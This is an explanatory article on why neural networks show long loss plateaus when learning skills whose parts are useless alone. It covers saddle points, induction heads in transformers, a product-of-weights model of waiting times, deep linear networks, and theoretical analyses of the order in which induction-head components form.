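# How neural networks learn skills whose parts are useless alone: plateaus, compositional depth and curricula

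## What it means for the parts of a skill to depend on each other

A neural network learns through small, repeated changes to its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Some skills need several parts of the network at once, and each part improves the output only if the others already work to some degree. Training on such a skill typically shows a long plateau with hardly any improvement, followed by rapid improvement. The standard example is the induction head, a mechanism that lets language models continue a pattern that occurred earlier in a text. Researchers have also studied the problem in small artificial tasks, where they can sometimes prove how long the plateau lasts. They have also looked for training data and training orders that shorten it.

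A *component* is a part of a network that does one step of a larger computation, and a *circuit* is a set of components that together carry out one identifiable computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, defines a circuit more formally as a subgraph of the network's computation whose nodes are components and whose edges are flows of information. Components are *mutually dependent* when each lowers the network's error only if the others already work at least a little.

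### Gradient descent, saddle points and plateaus

Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and its loss on one prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the model splits its probability evenly between two tokens, one of them right, its loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If it gives the right token a probability of 1, its loss is zero.

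Gradient descent lowers the loss step by step. For each weight $w$, the training program computes how much the loss $L$ would change if that weight moved by a tiny amount while all the others stayed where they are. That slope is a partial derivative, and the list of all the slopes is the gradient. Every weight then takes a small step against its own slope,

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

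where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Computing the slopes over a whole data set at every step would cost too much, so in practice programs use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates them from a small random batch of examples. The estimates are noisy but right on average.

Mutually dependent components are hard to learn mostly because each entry of the gradient measures the effect of changing one weight while all the others stay fixed. A weight moves only if a small change in it alone changes the loss. If two weights would solve a task together, but neither has any effect while the other is zero, then when both start at zero, both slopes are zero and neither weight moves.

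The smallest example has two weights, $u$ and $v$, and the loss $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-uv)^2$, which is zero when $uv=1$. The slope for $u$ is $-v(1-uv)$ and the slope for $v$ is $-u(1-uv)$. At $u=v=0$ both slopes are zero, although the loss is still 0.5. Moving both weights to 0.1 lowers the loss to about 0.490, while moving one to 0.1 and the other to −0.1 raises it to about 0.510. The point $u=v=0$ is therefore a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

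According to Grosse in *CSC321 Lecture 7*, a network exactly on a saddle point is stuck, but one slightly to the side can escape. Escaping takes time, though. With both weights at 0.01, the size of the slope for $u$ is about 0.01, a hundredth of what it would be if $v$ had reached 1. The loss therefore barely changes for many steps, and this stretch of training is called a plateau. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014) argued that plateaus of high error surround the saddle points of large networks, slow learning dramatically, and give the false impression of a local minimum, a point from which every direction leads uphill. It is hard to tell from a flat loss curve alone whether the network has finished learning or hasn't yet started on the skill.

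The length of the wait depends partly on the initialization, the values of the weights before training, which are usually small random numbers. Grosse gives the classic reason for the randomness, which is that two units with identical incoming and outgoing weights get identical updates, so they stay identical, while a small random difference lets them diverge. When components depend on each other, the randomness also matters because it leaves a slight trace of each component for the others to build on.

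### Attention heads, layers and the residual stream

Modern language models are transformers, networks that process all the tokens of a text in parallel through a stack of layers. At each position, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that starts as a representation of the token there. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its own result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the *residual stream* and describes it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and all the layers communicate through it. The stream can carry many messages at once because one component typically reads and writes in only a small subspace of it (often 64 or 128 dimensions out of hundreds or thousands). A message stays in the stream until a later layer removes it. It has no effect on the output until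 something reads it, which is half of the difficulty with induction heads.

Attention heads move information from one position to another. At each position, a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the stream at the current position. A layer usually also contains a multi-layer perceptron, which transforms each position separately, but induction heads can work without it. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head attends is separable from what it copies, so a head can get either one right and the other wrong.

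The heads within one layer run in parallel on the same input, so none of them can use another's result. A computation in which one head builds on another therefore needs at least two layers.

### One prompt, step by step

In the prompt "A B C D A", where the letters stand for arbitrary tokens, the next token is B if the text repeats itself. A single layer of attention does not have the information in the right place to predict this. The last position holds A and the second holds B, and *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) points out that these two positions initially share no information. A head at the last position could attend to the earlier A, but it would find only A there, not B.

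Elhage and colleagues showed that a one-layer transformer with only attention heads amounts to a large table of statistics. The table covers pairs of neighbouring tokens and skip-trigrams, in which an earlier token A and the current token B make C more likely as the next token. It helps with combinations that were common in the training data but fails on a pairing that first appears in the prompt.

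Two layers can do better, with two heads that work in sequence:

1. In the first layer, a *previous-token head* attends from every position to the one before it and writes down what it finds there. The position of B now carries a record that its predecessor was A. The position of C carries a record of B, and the final A carries a record of D.
2. In the second layer, the *induction head* at the final position forms its query from the current token, A. Its keys come from the predecessor records rather than from the tokens themselves. The only record that matches is the one at the position of B.
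3. The induction head therefore attends to the position of B, copies the token it finds there, and raises the probability of B as the next token.

Elhage and colleagues explain that the keys come from tokens shifted one place back, so a search for the current token lands on the token that followed its earlier occurrence. The procedure doesn't depend on which tokens A and B are, and in their experiments it worked on sequences of completely random tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) later used that test to define induction heads. On a repeated random sequence, an induction head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one ("prefix matching"), and its output must make the attended token more likely ("copying"). Olsson and colleagues also found that such heads appear within a narrow window early in the training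 of language models.

### Why neither half helps alone

Suppose the previous-token head works perfectly but the second layer is still random. Each position holds an accurate record of the token before it, but no component uses that record, so the prediction after the final A is no better than before. Making the head attend slightly more or less sharply to the previous token does not change the loss, so there is no gradient to build the head in the first place.

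Now suppose the reverse: the second-layer head can compare the current token with the predecessor records, but the first layer hasn't written any. The query for A then has nothing to match in the keys. If the head instead compared the current token with the other tokens directly, it would attend to the first A and copy that, which is wrong. Slightly improving how the head reads predecessor records can't lower the loss while there are none to read.

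In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) presume that neither part of the skill is useful alone ("Presumably, neither the previous token nor the induction head are useful on their own"), and the loss curve of their small two-layer transformer fits this presumption. Each training sequence showed the network two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image from the same class as one of the two, which the network had to label. Because the labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, the network could not memorize them and had to read them from the context. It soon reached 50% accuracy by dividing its probability between the two labels in the context, whereas dividing it among all five possible labels would have given 20%. It stayed there, at a loss of log 2, until the loss fell suddenly to almost zero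 and accuracy rose to 99.99%. Induction heads formed at the same time. Singh and colleagues suggest that the plateau may indicate a saddle point.

"Useless alone" is a slight exaggeration. In ordinary text, knowing the previous token directly helps to predict the next one, because many phrases are fixed, and a previous-token head could begin to form for that reason alone. Singh and colleagues saw a similar effect even in their artificial task. Early in training, the first-layer heads lowered the loss on their own, perhaps through skip-trigrams, but by the end they no longer did.

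An untrained head also provides some signal. Its attention spreads roughly evenly over the context, so it returns an average of everything there. Muşat and colleagues work out that, for a context of $N$ labelled items, this average contains the correct label diluted by a factor of about $N$, which still produces a gradient. The components of an induction head therefore start with a very weak gradient, which is why the plateau eventually ends. The dilution also suggests that a longer context should make the plateau last longer.

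### Independent, ordered and mutually dependent parts

The induction head is one of several ways in which a skill can divide into parts. Let $u$ and $v$ measure how far two components have formed, from 0 (absent) to 1 (complete), and consider how much they reduce the loss together. In the table, both components are at 0.01, so they have barely begun to form. The last two columns give the reduction in loss per unit of growth in each component, which is how strongly gradient descent pushes that component to grow.

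| Arrangement | Reduction in loss | Push on $u$ | Push on $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent: each part helps alone | $u+v$ | 1 | 1 |
| Ordered: $v$ helps only after $u$ | $u+uv$ | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| Mutually dependent: the parts help only together | $uv$ | 0.01 | 0.01 |

When the parts are independent, they grow from the first step and the loss falls at once. When they are ordered, $v$ hardly moves at first, but $u$ can grow without $v$, and the gradient on $v$ grows with $u$. The delay lasts only as long as $u$ takes to grow. When the parts are mutually dependent, neither can grow first. Both start very small, and the delay ends only after each has slowly grown enough to speed up the other's growth.

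Real networks mix these arrangements. The network that Singh and colleagues studied developed several induction heads that were nearly independent of one another. The strongest head alone gave about 98% accuracy, and so did all the others together without it. Yet every induction head needed previous-token heads in the layer below. The task also had an ordered element, since narrowing the guess to the two labels in the context improves performance by itself, and picking the right one of the two improves it further.

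The order in which skills appear during training is only weak evidence of how they depend on each other. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) describes a "Domino effect", in which some skills start to improve just when others are complete. Ordered dependence could produce this pattern, but so could competition for resources. The paper reproduces the effect with a model that it interprets in terms of resources, and skills that compete for the same resources can improve one after another without depending on each other's results.

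Whether the parts of a skill depend on each other also depends on how finely the skill is divided. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) examines a simplified attention model that learns one head at a time, starting with the most prominent feature of the data. Its loss falls in abrupt steps, and between steps the model lingers near a fixed point of the training dynamics. These plateaus appear even though each new head is useful by itself, probably because the query, key and output weights within a head multiply one another, so each has little effect while the others are near zero.

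Researchers call this stepwise pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), it arises when the initial weights are small, and researchers have proved it for linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks on particular data. It was still an open question whether the pattern holds throughout training in deeper networks. Barez and colleagues say the connection between saddle points and the specialization of attention heads is not yet fully established in realistic transformers.

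### What there is to explain

A plateau is easy to see in a small network with one task. In a large language model, it is usually hidden because the total loss averages over many skills. Barez and colleagues describe a model of this in which each skill is learned abruptly, at a time that depends on how often the skill is needed in the data, while the total loss declines smoothly. For a large model, "plateau" therefore has to mean a flat stretch in the loss on examples that need the skill.

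The obvious thing to ask about a plateau is how long it lasts, and the answer can come in training steps, in examples, or (in mathematical work) in the continuous time of an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The length may depend on the number of mutually dependent components, on how many of them must work one after another, on the size of the initial weights, and on the data. Some of these are under the control of whoever trains the network, so there is also a practical question: whether easier examples, a better order of examples, or a direct training signal for a single component can shorten the wait. (The "Nested Learning" of Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, a proposal from Google for designing model architectures, is a different idea with a similar name: it treats a model and its training as optimization problems nested inside one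 another.)

A network can make progress while its loss is flat. In the two-weight example, the weights grow throughout the plateau, but too slowly to show in the loss. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) found the same in small transformers on algorithmic tasks. The attention patterns moved towards their final form well before the loss fell, and intervening directly on attention changed how long the plateau lasted. This hidden progress matters because without it, the end of a plateau would be a matter of luck and no measurement could predict it.

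## The product model: how the plateau grows with the number of parts

The example with two weights extends to any number of them. Suppose that $K$ weights have to multiply to 1, so that the loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - w_1 w_2 \cdots w_K)^2,$$

and that every weight starts at the same small value $\varepsilon$. Each weight measures how far one component has formed. The product stays near zero until all the weights are fairly large, so the components are mutually dependent in the strictest sense. The model leaves out nearly everything else about a real network, but it gives an explicit formula for the length of the plateau.

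### The waiting time for K weights

Write $P$ for the product of all the weights. In continuous time, gradient descent moves each weight at the speed

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = (1-P)\prod_{j\neq i} w_j .$$

The factor $1-P$ is the remaining error, which stays close to 1 until the weights have almost finished growing. The other factor is the product of all the *other* weights. Since the weights start equal, they stay equal, and early growth follows

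$$\frac{dw}{dt} \approx w^{K-1}.$$

With two weights, each grows in proportion to its own size, like money at compound interest. With three, the speed is the square of the size, so a weight of 0.1 grows at a speed of only 0.01. Integrating $dw/w^{K-1}$ from $\varepsilon$ to 1 gives the waiting time

$$T = \begin{cases} \ln(1/\varepsilon), & K=2,\\[4pt] \dfrac{\varepsilon^{-(K-2)}-1}{K-2}, & K\geq 3.\end{cases}$$

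| Number of parts $K$ | Start at 0.5 | Start at 0.1 | Start at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 99 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 49.5 | 5,000 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 333 | 333,000 |

These waits are in units of continuous time. Dividing them by the learning rate gives the number of steps, so five weights that start at 0.1 take about 3,300 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. Leaving out the factor $1-P$ makes little difference. If we keep it and measure the time until the product reaches one half, the four waits in the middle column become 2.3, 9.1, 49.7 and 333.3.

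For a fixed small start, each additional part multiplies the wait by a factor that approaches $1/\varepsilon$, so the wait grows roughly exponentially in $K$. Making the start ten times smaller adds 2.3 units to the wait when $K=2$, but multiplies the wait by about a thousand when $K=5$.

The same equation explains why the loss falls abruptly at the end. With five weights, each weight takes 292 of the 333 time units to grow from 0.1 to 0.2, and the loss is still above 0.499 at that point. The growth from 0.5 to 1 takes just over two units. The weights follow one smooth curve throughout, including during the drop.

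### Fixing one part, and starting from unequal values

If one weight is held at its final value of 1, it drops out of every product and the others behave as though there were only $K-1$ parts. When the free weights start at 0.1, fixing one of five weights cuts the wait from 333 to 49.5. Fixing a second cuts it to 9, and a third to 2.3. With four fixed, the last weight has a full gradient from the first step, and its error shrinks exponentially with no plateau.

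The fixed part doesn't have to be perfect. Holding it at one half instead of 1 halves the early speed of the others, so they take roughly twice as long to form, but a factor of two is small compared with a factor of $1/\varepsilon$. The model therefore predicts that clamping, which means fixing one component throughout training, will make the rest form much sooner, and that the gain will be larger when more parts are missing. Singh and colleagues used clamping on real transformers as well as on a toy model.

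Real components don't start equal. Multiplying each weight's speed by twice the weight itself gives

$$\frac{d(w_i^2)}{dt} = 2(1-P)P,$$

which is the same for every weight. All the squares grow by the same amount, so the difference $w_i^2 - w_j^2$ between any two of them never changes during training. A weight with a head start keeps it, but the lead matters less and less as both grow.

If three weights start at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, the large one hardly moves at first, so it acts almost like a clamped part, and the wait is 3.7 instead of 9. One badly formed part is only a modest handicap. If the weights start at 0.1, 0.1 and 0.01, the smallest has the largest slope, because its slope is the product of the other two weights. It therefore catches up, and the wait is 13.8. Starting that weight at exactly zero raises the wait only to 14.7. Two badly formed parts are much worse. If two of the three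 weights start at exactly zero, every slope is zero and training never begins.

### From single weights to vectors

A component of a real network is a direction in a space with many dimensions rather than a single number. The simplest version with vectors has a target matrix $ab^\top$, the table of all products of an entry of $a$ with an entry of $b$, and a model that learns two vectors $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ under squared error. The first vector then moves according to

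$$\frac{d\hat a}{dt} = a\,(b\cdot\hat b) - \hat a\,|\hat b|^2,$$

and the second follows the mirror image. The first term pulls $\hat a$ towards its target, but only as strongly as $\hat b$ already points at *its* target. The second term shrinks whatever $\hat a$ contains.

In many dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so the shrinking term dominates at first. The loss falls early on because the random initial content decays, not because the network is learning the target. This early fall could not appear with single weights. The loss then flattens out, and drops along an S-shaped curve once the correct directions have grown.

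A component can start out almost absent, with a small $\varepsilon$, even in a network whose weights are of ordinary size. A random vector of length 1 in $d$ dimensions typically has an overlap of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ with any given direction, which is 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000.

The plateau depends on the target's *rank*, the number of vector pairs in it. In simulations with 100-dimensional vectors, a target of rank 1 gives the S-curve, while a target of rank 100 (full rank) gives no plateau, and the loss falls exponentially at first and then more slowly, as a power of time. At full rank, the model has 100 random vectors on each side, which together span the space, so every target direction receives some gradient from the start. At low rank, the model has only a few vectors, and they start far from all of the target's vectors. The plateau does not shrink steadily as rank increases,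 though, since it was longer at rank 10 than at rank 1.

The optimizer and the loss also affect the plateaus. In a few informal runs with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, a plateau reappeared at full rank. Replacing squared error with cross-entropy, the log-probability loss of language models, produced two plateaus at rank 2. These runs used few random seeds and nobody has a good theory for them, so they are mainly a reason not to apply the product model's exact plateau lengths to language models.

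Singh and colleagues extended the model to three vectors, with the loss

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j,k}\left(a_i b_j c_k - \hat a_i \hat b_j \hat c_k\right)^2 .$$

When all three vectors were trained together, the loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped abruptly. With $\hat c$ clamped to its final value, the drop came earlier but was still abrupt. With both $\hat b$ and $\hat c$ clamped, the plateau disappeared and the loss fell exponentially. These results match the formula for $K=3$, 2 and 1, respectively.

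They also proved that the point where all three vectors are zero is a saddle point, and the proof explains why three parts are so much slower to learn than two. With two vectors, the loss curves downward in some direction at the saddle, so the network moves away exponentially fast. With three or more, the second derivatives are all zero too. If the weights all equal $w$, the loss near the saddle is about $\tfrac12 - w^K$, so it gets flatter with each part that the skill needs.

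Singh and colleagues also took snapshots of a normal training run, replaced $\hat b$ and $\hat c$ in each snapshot with their true values, and measured the loss. The loss still dropped abruptly, because progress on $\hat a$ during the run had depended on $\hat b$ and $\hat c$. The model learned $\hat a$ smoothly only when $\hat b$ and $\hat c$ were clamped from the start of training.

### Deep linear networks

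The product model is the smallest case of a *deep linear network*, which multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another with nothing nonlinear in between. Such a network can only compute linear functions, but its training is nonlinear because the matrices multiply each other. Any target matrix splits into independent *modes*, each a pair of input and output directions with a strength $s$ (its singular value). Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, give the equation for the amount $P$ of a mode that $K$ layers have learned,

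$$\frac{dP}{dt} = K\,(s-P)\,P^{\,2-2/K},$$

when the layers are balanced and the modes do not mix. For $s=1$ this is the product model again, written for the product instead of for one weight.

With two layers, the solution is a logistic curve, and the time until a mode is half learned is $\ln(s/P_0-1)/(2s)$, where $s$ is the mode's strength and $P_0$ is its starting size. If every mode starts at 0.01, a mode of strength 2 is half learned after 1.3 units of time, one of strength 1 after 2.3, and one of strength 0.5 after 3.9. The loss therefore falls in steps, with a plateau before each. The steps happen at different times because the modes, which do not depend on each other, have different strengths, while the wait before any single mode is learned occurs because its layers are multiplied together.

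Corlouer and colleagues found that the noise in SGD does little to push the network off the saddle. In their equations, the random part of a mode's movement is proportional to a power of $P$, so it almost vanishes while the mode is small, and it peaks shortly before the mode is complete. In a six-layer network with five modes, SGD learned the modes in the same order as gradient descent without noise, and typically took longer.

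Nonlinear networks are harder to analyse, but a recent theorem carries the escape law over to them. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, consider networks of any depth with smooth activation functions, in which some of the first layers start at a small scale $\varepsilon$ and the rest at a normal size. If $K$ is the number of small layers, the time to leave the saddle is proportional to

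$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\quad (K=1),\qquad \frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\Gamma}\quad (K=2),\qquad \frac{\varepsilon^{-(K-2)}}{\Gamma}\quad (K\geq3),$$

where $\Gamma$ is the strength of the linear correlation between the inputs and the target. The powers of $\varepsilon$ are those of the product model. The total depth affects only the constant in front, so a network with twenty layers, two of them small, has the mild logarithmic wait of two parts. The normal-sized layers barely move before the escape and act much like clamped weights.

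The differences of squares are no longer exactly constant in a nonlinear network. Rawal and DeWeese prove that they change very little near the saddle, where a smooth activation function is nearly a straight line, and that the change stays small until the network escapes it.

They tested the law for one to six small layers. For each number of layers, they fitted the unknown constant at one starting scale and used it to predict the escape times at the others. The predictions closely matched the measured times. The law also held on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, and with SGD in place of continuous time. The effect of the signal $\Gamma$ also matched the theorem. When two features of the target pulled the first layer in partly opposite directions, the escape took longer, although neither feature had become weaker.

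The theorem has two limits that matter for skills like the induction head. It covers only the first escape, not any later plateau. It also requires $\Gamma>0$, so the target must be linearly correlated with the input (an *information exponent* of one). Targets without this correlation can take much longer to learn.

### Larger starting weights and residual connections

In the formula, larger initial weights shorten the plateau. Starting from 0.5 instead of 0.1 cuts the wait for five parts from 333 to 2.3. In a real network, however, large initial weights can put training in what theorists call the *lazy* regime, in which the internal features stay close to their random starting state and the network fits the data by recombining them. The plateau comes with the opposite regime, in which the network builds new features.

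With many layers, even weights of ordinary size usually have a tiny product. The standard Xavier initialization draws weights at random with a variance chosen to keep the size of the signal constant on average, which is a variance of 1 for layers of a single weight. If the distribution is Gaussian, the average absolute value of a weight is just under 0.8, so the expected absolute value of a product of 50 weights is below 0.00002. In *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, Shamir (2018) proved that gradient descent from this initialization almost always needs a number of steps exponential in $K$, and that an exponential number is also enough.

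Starting every weight near 1 avoids a tiny product at the start, but Shamir proved that training is still slow if the target is negative. In his example, seven weights start near 1 and must multiply to −1. All of them shrink at first, since that brings the product down towards the target. Once they are below 1, the product and the gradients become tiny, and the weights barely move until one of them crosses zero. Then the others grow again and training finishes quickly. The length of the slow phase grows exponentially with $K$. Experiments with 25-by-25 matrices suggested that the problem is not limited to single weights, although Shamir stresses that the result does not rule out efficient training of deep linear networks in general.

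Starting the weights at unequal values avoids this. *Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Residual Networks* (Wu, Wang and Ma, 2019) proposed a "zero-asymmetric" initialization and proved that the number of steps then grows only as the cube of the depth, for any target matrix. In the product model, suppose one weight starts at 0 and all the others at 1. Because the differences between the squared weights stay constant, the square of each other weight always exceeds the square of the first by exactly 1, so none of the others can fall below 1. The first weight therefore has a full-sized slope from the beginning, whichever sign the target has, and the product never gets stuck near zero.

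Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, make each layer's factor start near 1. A layer with a small weight $r$ multiplies its input by $1+r$ instead of by $r$, so the slope for each $r$ contains a product of factors near 1. *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* (2026) extends its analysis to linear residual networks whose updates are scaled down in proportion to depth, and proves that they converge exponentially at a rate that does not get worse with depth. The result assumes that a conserved margin, averaged over the layers, stays away from zero and that the network's overall map stays bounded during training.

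*Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities* (2017) points out that a residual connection in a linear network only provides a better starting point for training, and argues that the benefit is larger in nonlinear networks. In its experiments, subtracting the identity matrix from the initial weights, which cancels the residual connections at the start, made performance only slightly worse.

It would be wrong to conclude that transformers, which have residual connections everywhere, have no such plateaus. For two layers,

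$$(1+r_1)(1+r_2) = 1 + r_1 + r_2 + r_1r_2 .$$

The single terms $r_1$ and $r_2$ each use one layer and skip the other. If these terms help with the task, both layers have a gradient from the first step. But an induction head needs the term $r_1r_2$, in which the second layer uses the first layer's output. If only that term lowers the loss, $r_1$ and $r_2$ follow the product model again, starting from small values. Residual connections keep a signal from fading in a deep network, but that doesn't make half a circuit useful by itself.

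### Independent parts with an all-or-nothing score

A skill can also appear suddenly when its parts do not depend on each other. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained image generators on simple shapes that varied in form, colour and size, and left some combinations out of the training data. They scored each generated image by multiplying the probabilities that its form, colour and size were right. The ability to draw a small blue triangle, which differed in two properties from anything in the training data, appeared abruptly at around the 40th pass through the data. A score that added the three probabilities instead rose smoothly over the same period. Colour was the last property the models learned, and until then it kept the product low.

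Their toy model makes the difference from the product of weights precise. Suppose that a skill has $m$ parts and that at every step the network learns each missing part with probability $p$, regardless of the others. After $t$ steps the chance of having all of them is

$$\left(1-(1-p)^t\right)^m .$$

With $p=0.01$ and 16 parts, each part has a 63% chance of being in place after 100 steps, but the chance that all 16 are in place is less than 0.1%. A score that requires all the parts therefore stays flat for a while and then rises steeply, much like the end of a plateau.

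The two models differ in how fast the delay grows with the number of parts. In the product model, going from 2 parts to 5 multiplies the delay by about 145. In the other model, the delay grows only with the logarithm of the number of parts. The chance reaches one half after 69 steps for one part, 183 for 4 and 315 for 16, and each further quadrupling adds about 138 steps.

Independent parts are learned side by side, so the skill appears once the slowest is learned, whereas mutually dependent parts slow each other down. An abrupt rise in a test score is therefore poor evidence of mutual dependence, especially when the score gives no credit for partial success. Supplying one part in advance is a better test. With four independent parts, this shortens the delay from 183 steps to 158 and doesn't change how fast the network learns the other three. With four mutually dependent parts that start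 at 0.1, it shortens the delay from 49.5 to 9.

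## The order in which an induction head's parts are learned

In the product model, the parts of a skill are interchangeable, but the parts of an induction head do different jobs. The network needs a previous-token head in the first layer, matching in the second, and output weights that turn what the second layer retrieves into a prediction. According to most theories of small transformers, a network learns these parts in the reverse of the order in which it uses them, starting with the output weights and ending with the previous-token head.

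### Guessing among the labels in the context

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, trained a two-layer transformer on a task like the one that Singh and colleagues used. Each sequence contained $N$ items, each followed by its label, and then a target item whose label the network had to predict. At least one item in the context belonged to the same class as the target. From here on, $L$ is the number of possible labels, not the loss. Usually $L=32$ and $N=8$. Each transformer layer had one attention head, and a small three-layer classifier turned the transformer's output into probabilities for the $L$ labels.

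A network can solve this task by memorizing the label of every class or by reading the label from the context. With more classes, memorizing takes longer and the network is more likely to read from the context. Once it can do that, the loss is near zero and memorization stops. To study the induction head more directly, Reddy added sequences with new classes and randomly assigned labels, which the network could not solve by memorizing.

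Accuracy on new classes first rose slowly and then jumped to 100%. Reddy followed both phases with four progress measures, quantities other than the loss that track how far a component has formed:

- the attention that a token pays to the one before it, in the first layer
- the attention that the target pays to its correct label, in the second layer
- the total attention that the target pays to all $N$ labels, in the second layer
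- the probability that the network predicts any label from the context, right or wrong.

The first two measures, which describe an induction head, rose only at the jump, while the last two rose during the slow phase. During that phase, the network was learning to guess among the eight labels in the context instead of all 32, which raises accuracy from about 3% to 12.5% without requiring it to match items to labels. Singh and colleagues' network was at the same stage when it divided its probability between two labels out of five.

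Either of the two early changes could have led to the jump. To find out which one did, Reddy used a minimal model in which three parameters controlled all the attention. One of them set how much more the target attended to labels than to items. Fixing it at zero made no difference to the jump, so the classifier's progress was the likely cause.

### Three nested steps

Reddy then reduced the whole network to three numbers that start at zero. In the first layer, $a$ sets how strongly a label attends to the item just before it. In the second, $b$ sets how strongly the target attends to a label whose recorded item matches it. In the classifier, $c$ sets how well the output weights line up with the labels they receive. The loss is

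$$\text{loss} = \ln\!\left(1+(N-1)\,e^{-z}+(L-N)\,e^{-z'}\right),$$

$$z=\frac{e^{y}-1}{e^{y}+2N}\,c,\qquad z'=\frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N}\,c,\qquad y=b\,\frac{e^{a}}{e^{a}+N}.$$

The formula nests three logits, which are scores that a softmax turns into probabilities or attention weights. The innermost fraction, $e^a/(e^a+N)$, is the share of the correct label's attention that goes to its own item. Multiplying it by $b$ gives $y$, the target's score for that label. The target's attention to the correct label is $e^y/(e^y+2N)$, and $c$ converts this attention into a lead over the wrong answers. The correct label leads each of the $N-1$ other labels in the context by $z$, and each of the $L-N$ absent labels by $z'$.

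When all three numbers are zero, attention is uniform and the classifier receives a faint average of the whole context. It has no way to tell the correct label from the others in the context, since $z$ is zero whatever the value of $c$. But it can tell labels that are present from labels that are absent, because $z'=c/(2N+1)$. Increasing $c$ therefore lowers the loss by itself, with an initial slope of size

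$$\frac{L-N}{L\,(2N+1)},$$

while the slopes for $a$ and $b$ are exactly zero.

With $N=8$ and $L=32$, the push on $c$ starts at about 0.044. While $a$, $b$ and $c$ are small, the push on $b$ is about $0.006\,c$, and the push on $a$ is about $0.9\,b$ times the push on $b$. So $c$ has to grow before $b$ can, and $b$ has to grow before $a$ can. After that, the exponentials make the loss fall steeply. Reddy calls this an intrinsic curriculum, because the easy problem of guessing from the context trains a part that the hard problem needs. In the earlier table's terms, the parts are ordered rather than strictly mutually dependent.

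### Removing the easy problem

The push on $c$ is proportional to $L-N$, so it disappears if every context contains every label. Reddy tested this by setting $L=N=8$ in the minimal model, with each label appearing once. Two of six runs found the in-context solution, while four improved slowly and settled on a worse solution. The full two-layer transformer also learned reliably when $L$ was larger than $N$ but not when they were equal.

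Six runs are not many, but the formula predicts this kind of failure. With $L=N=8$ and small values of $b$ and $c$, it becomes

$$\text{loss}\approx 2.08-0.006\,bc ,$$

which is the product model with two parts and a very weak push. The starting point is now a saddle point with two ways down. If $b$ and $c$ both become positive, the network builds an induction head. If both become negative, their product is still positive, so the loss also falls, but the target now attends away from the correct label and the classifier counts each label it receives as evidence against that label. In Reddy's simulations of the reduced model, small differences in the starting point decided between the in-context solution and the worse one. Even the successful path took much longer than with $L>N$.

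### Why the wait grows with the square of the context

Reddy chose the three numbers by hand. Muşat and colleagues showed that gradient descent on a simplified transformer produces something very close to them. In their task, the items, labels and positions are new random vectors in every sequence, so there is nothing to memorize. They assumed that all weights start at zero, that each step uses the exact gradient of the average loss over all possible data (the "population loss"), and that the data are isotropic, meaning that rotating all the item and label vectors together, or all the position vectors together, doesn't change their distribution.

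Under these assumptions, they proved that the weights never leave a 19-dimensional subspace, however large the network is. With 32-dimensional vectors, the network has 28,672 weights. The proof uses symmetry. Rotating every item and label in the same way leaves the data distribution unchanged, so the average gradient must stay the same too. The rotation also rotates the blocks of the gradient that concern items and labels, so each of these blocks must be unchanged by every rotation. Only multiples of the identity matrix meet this condition, which leaves one free number per block. Blocks that concern positions may also contain a multiple of the fixed shift that links a label's position to its item's, and blocks that mix content with position must be zero. Zero weights have this structure, and each step of gradient descent preserves it.

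Only three of the 19 numbers became large in the experiments, and they correspond to Reddy's $a$, $b$ and $c$. Training those three alone produced an induction head slightly sooner than training everything. Based on these observations, which are not part of the theorem, Muşat and colleagues studied the three numbers by themselves in a second proof. They also assumed continuous time, input vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, a target that always matches the last pair in the context, and attention that excludes a token's own position.

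For large $N$, and as long as attention is still nearly uniform, their equations simplify to

$$\frac{dc}{dt}\approx\frac{1-c}{N},\qquad \frac{db}{dt}\approx\frac{c\,e^{a}}{2N^{2}},\qquad \frac{da}{dt}\approx b\,\frac{db}{dt}.$$

The output number $c$ moves first because its signal comes only from the diluted correct label in the average of the context. The matching number $b$ is slower because its signal passes through two untrained averages. The first layer spreads its attention over everything before a label, so only a small part of the label's record comes from its own item, and the second layer then dilutes the correct label again. Together, the two dilutions give the factor of $N^2$. The first-layer number $a$ has no slope while $b$ is zero, because nothing uses the records yet.

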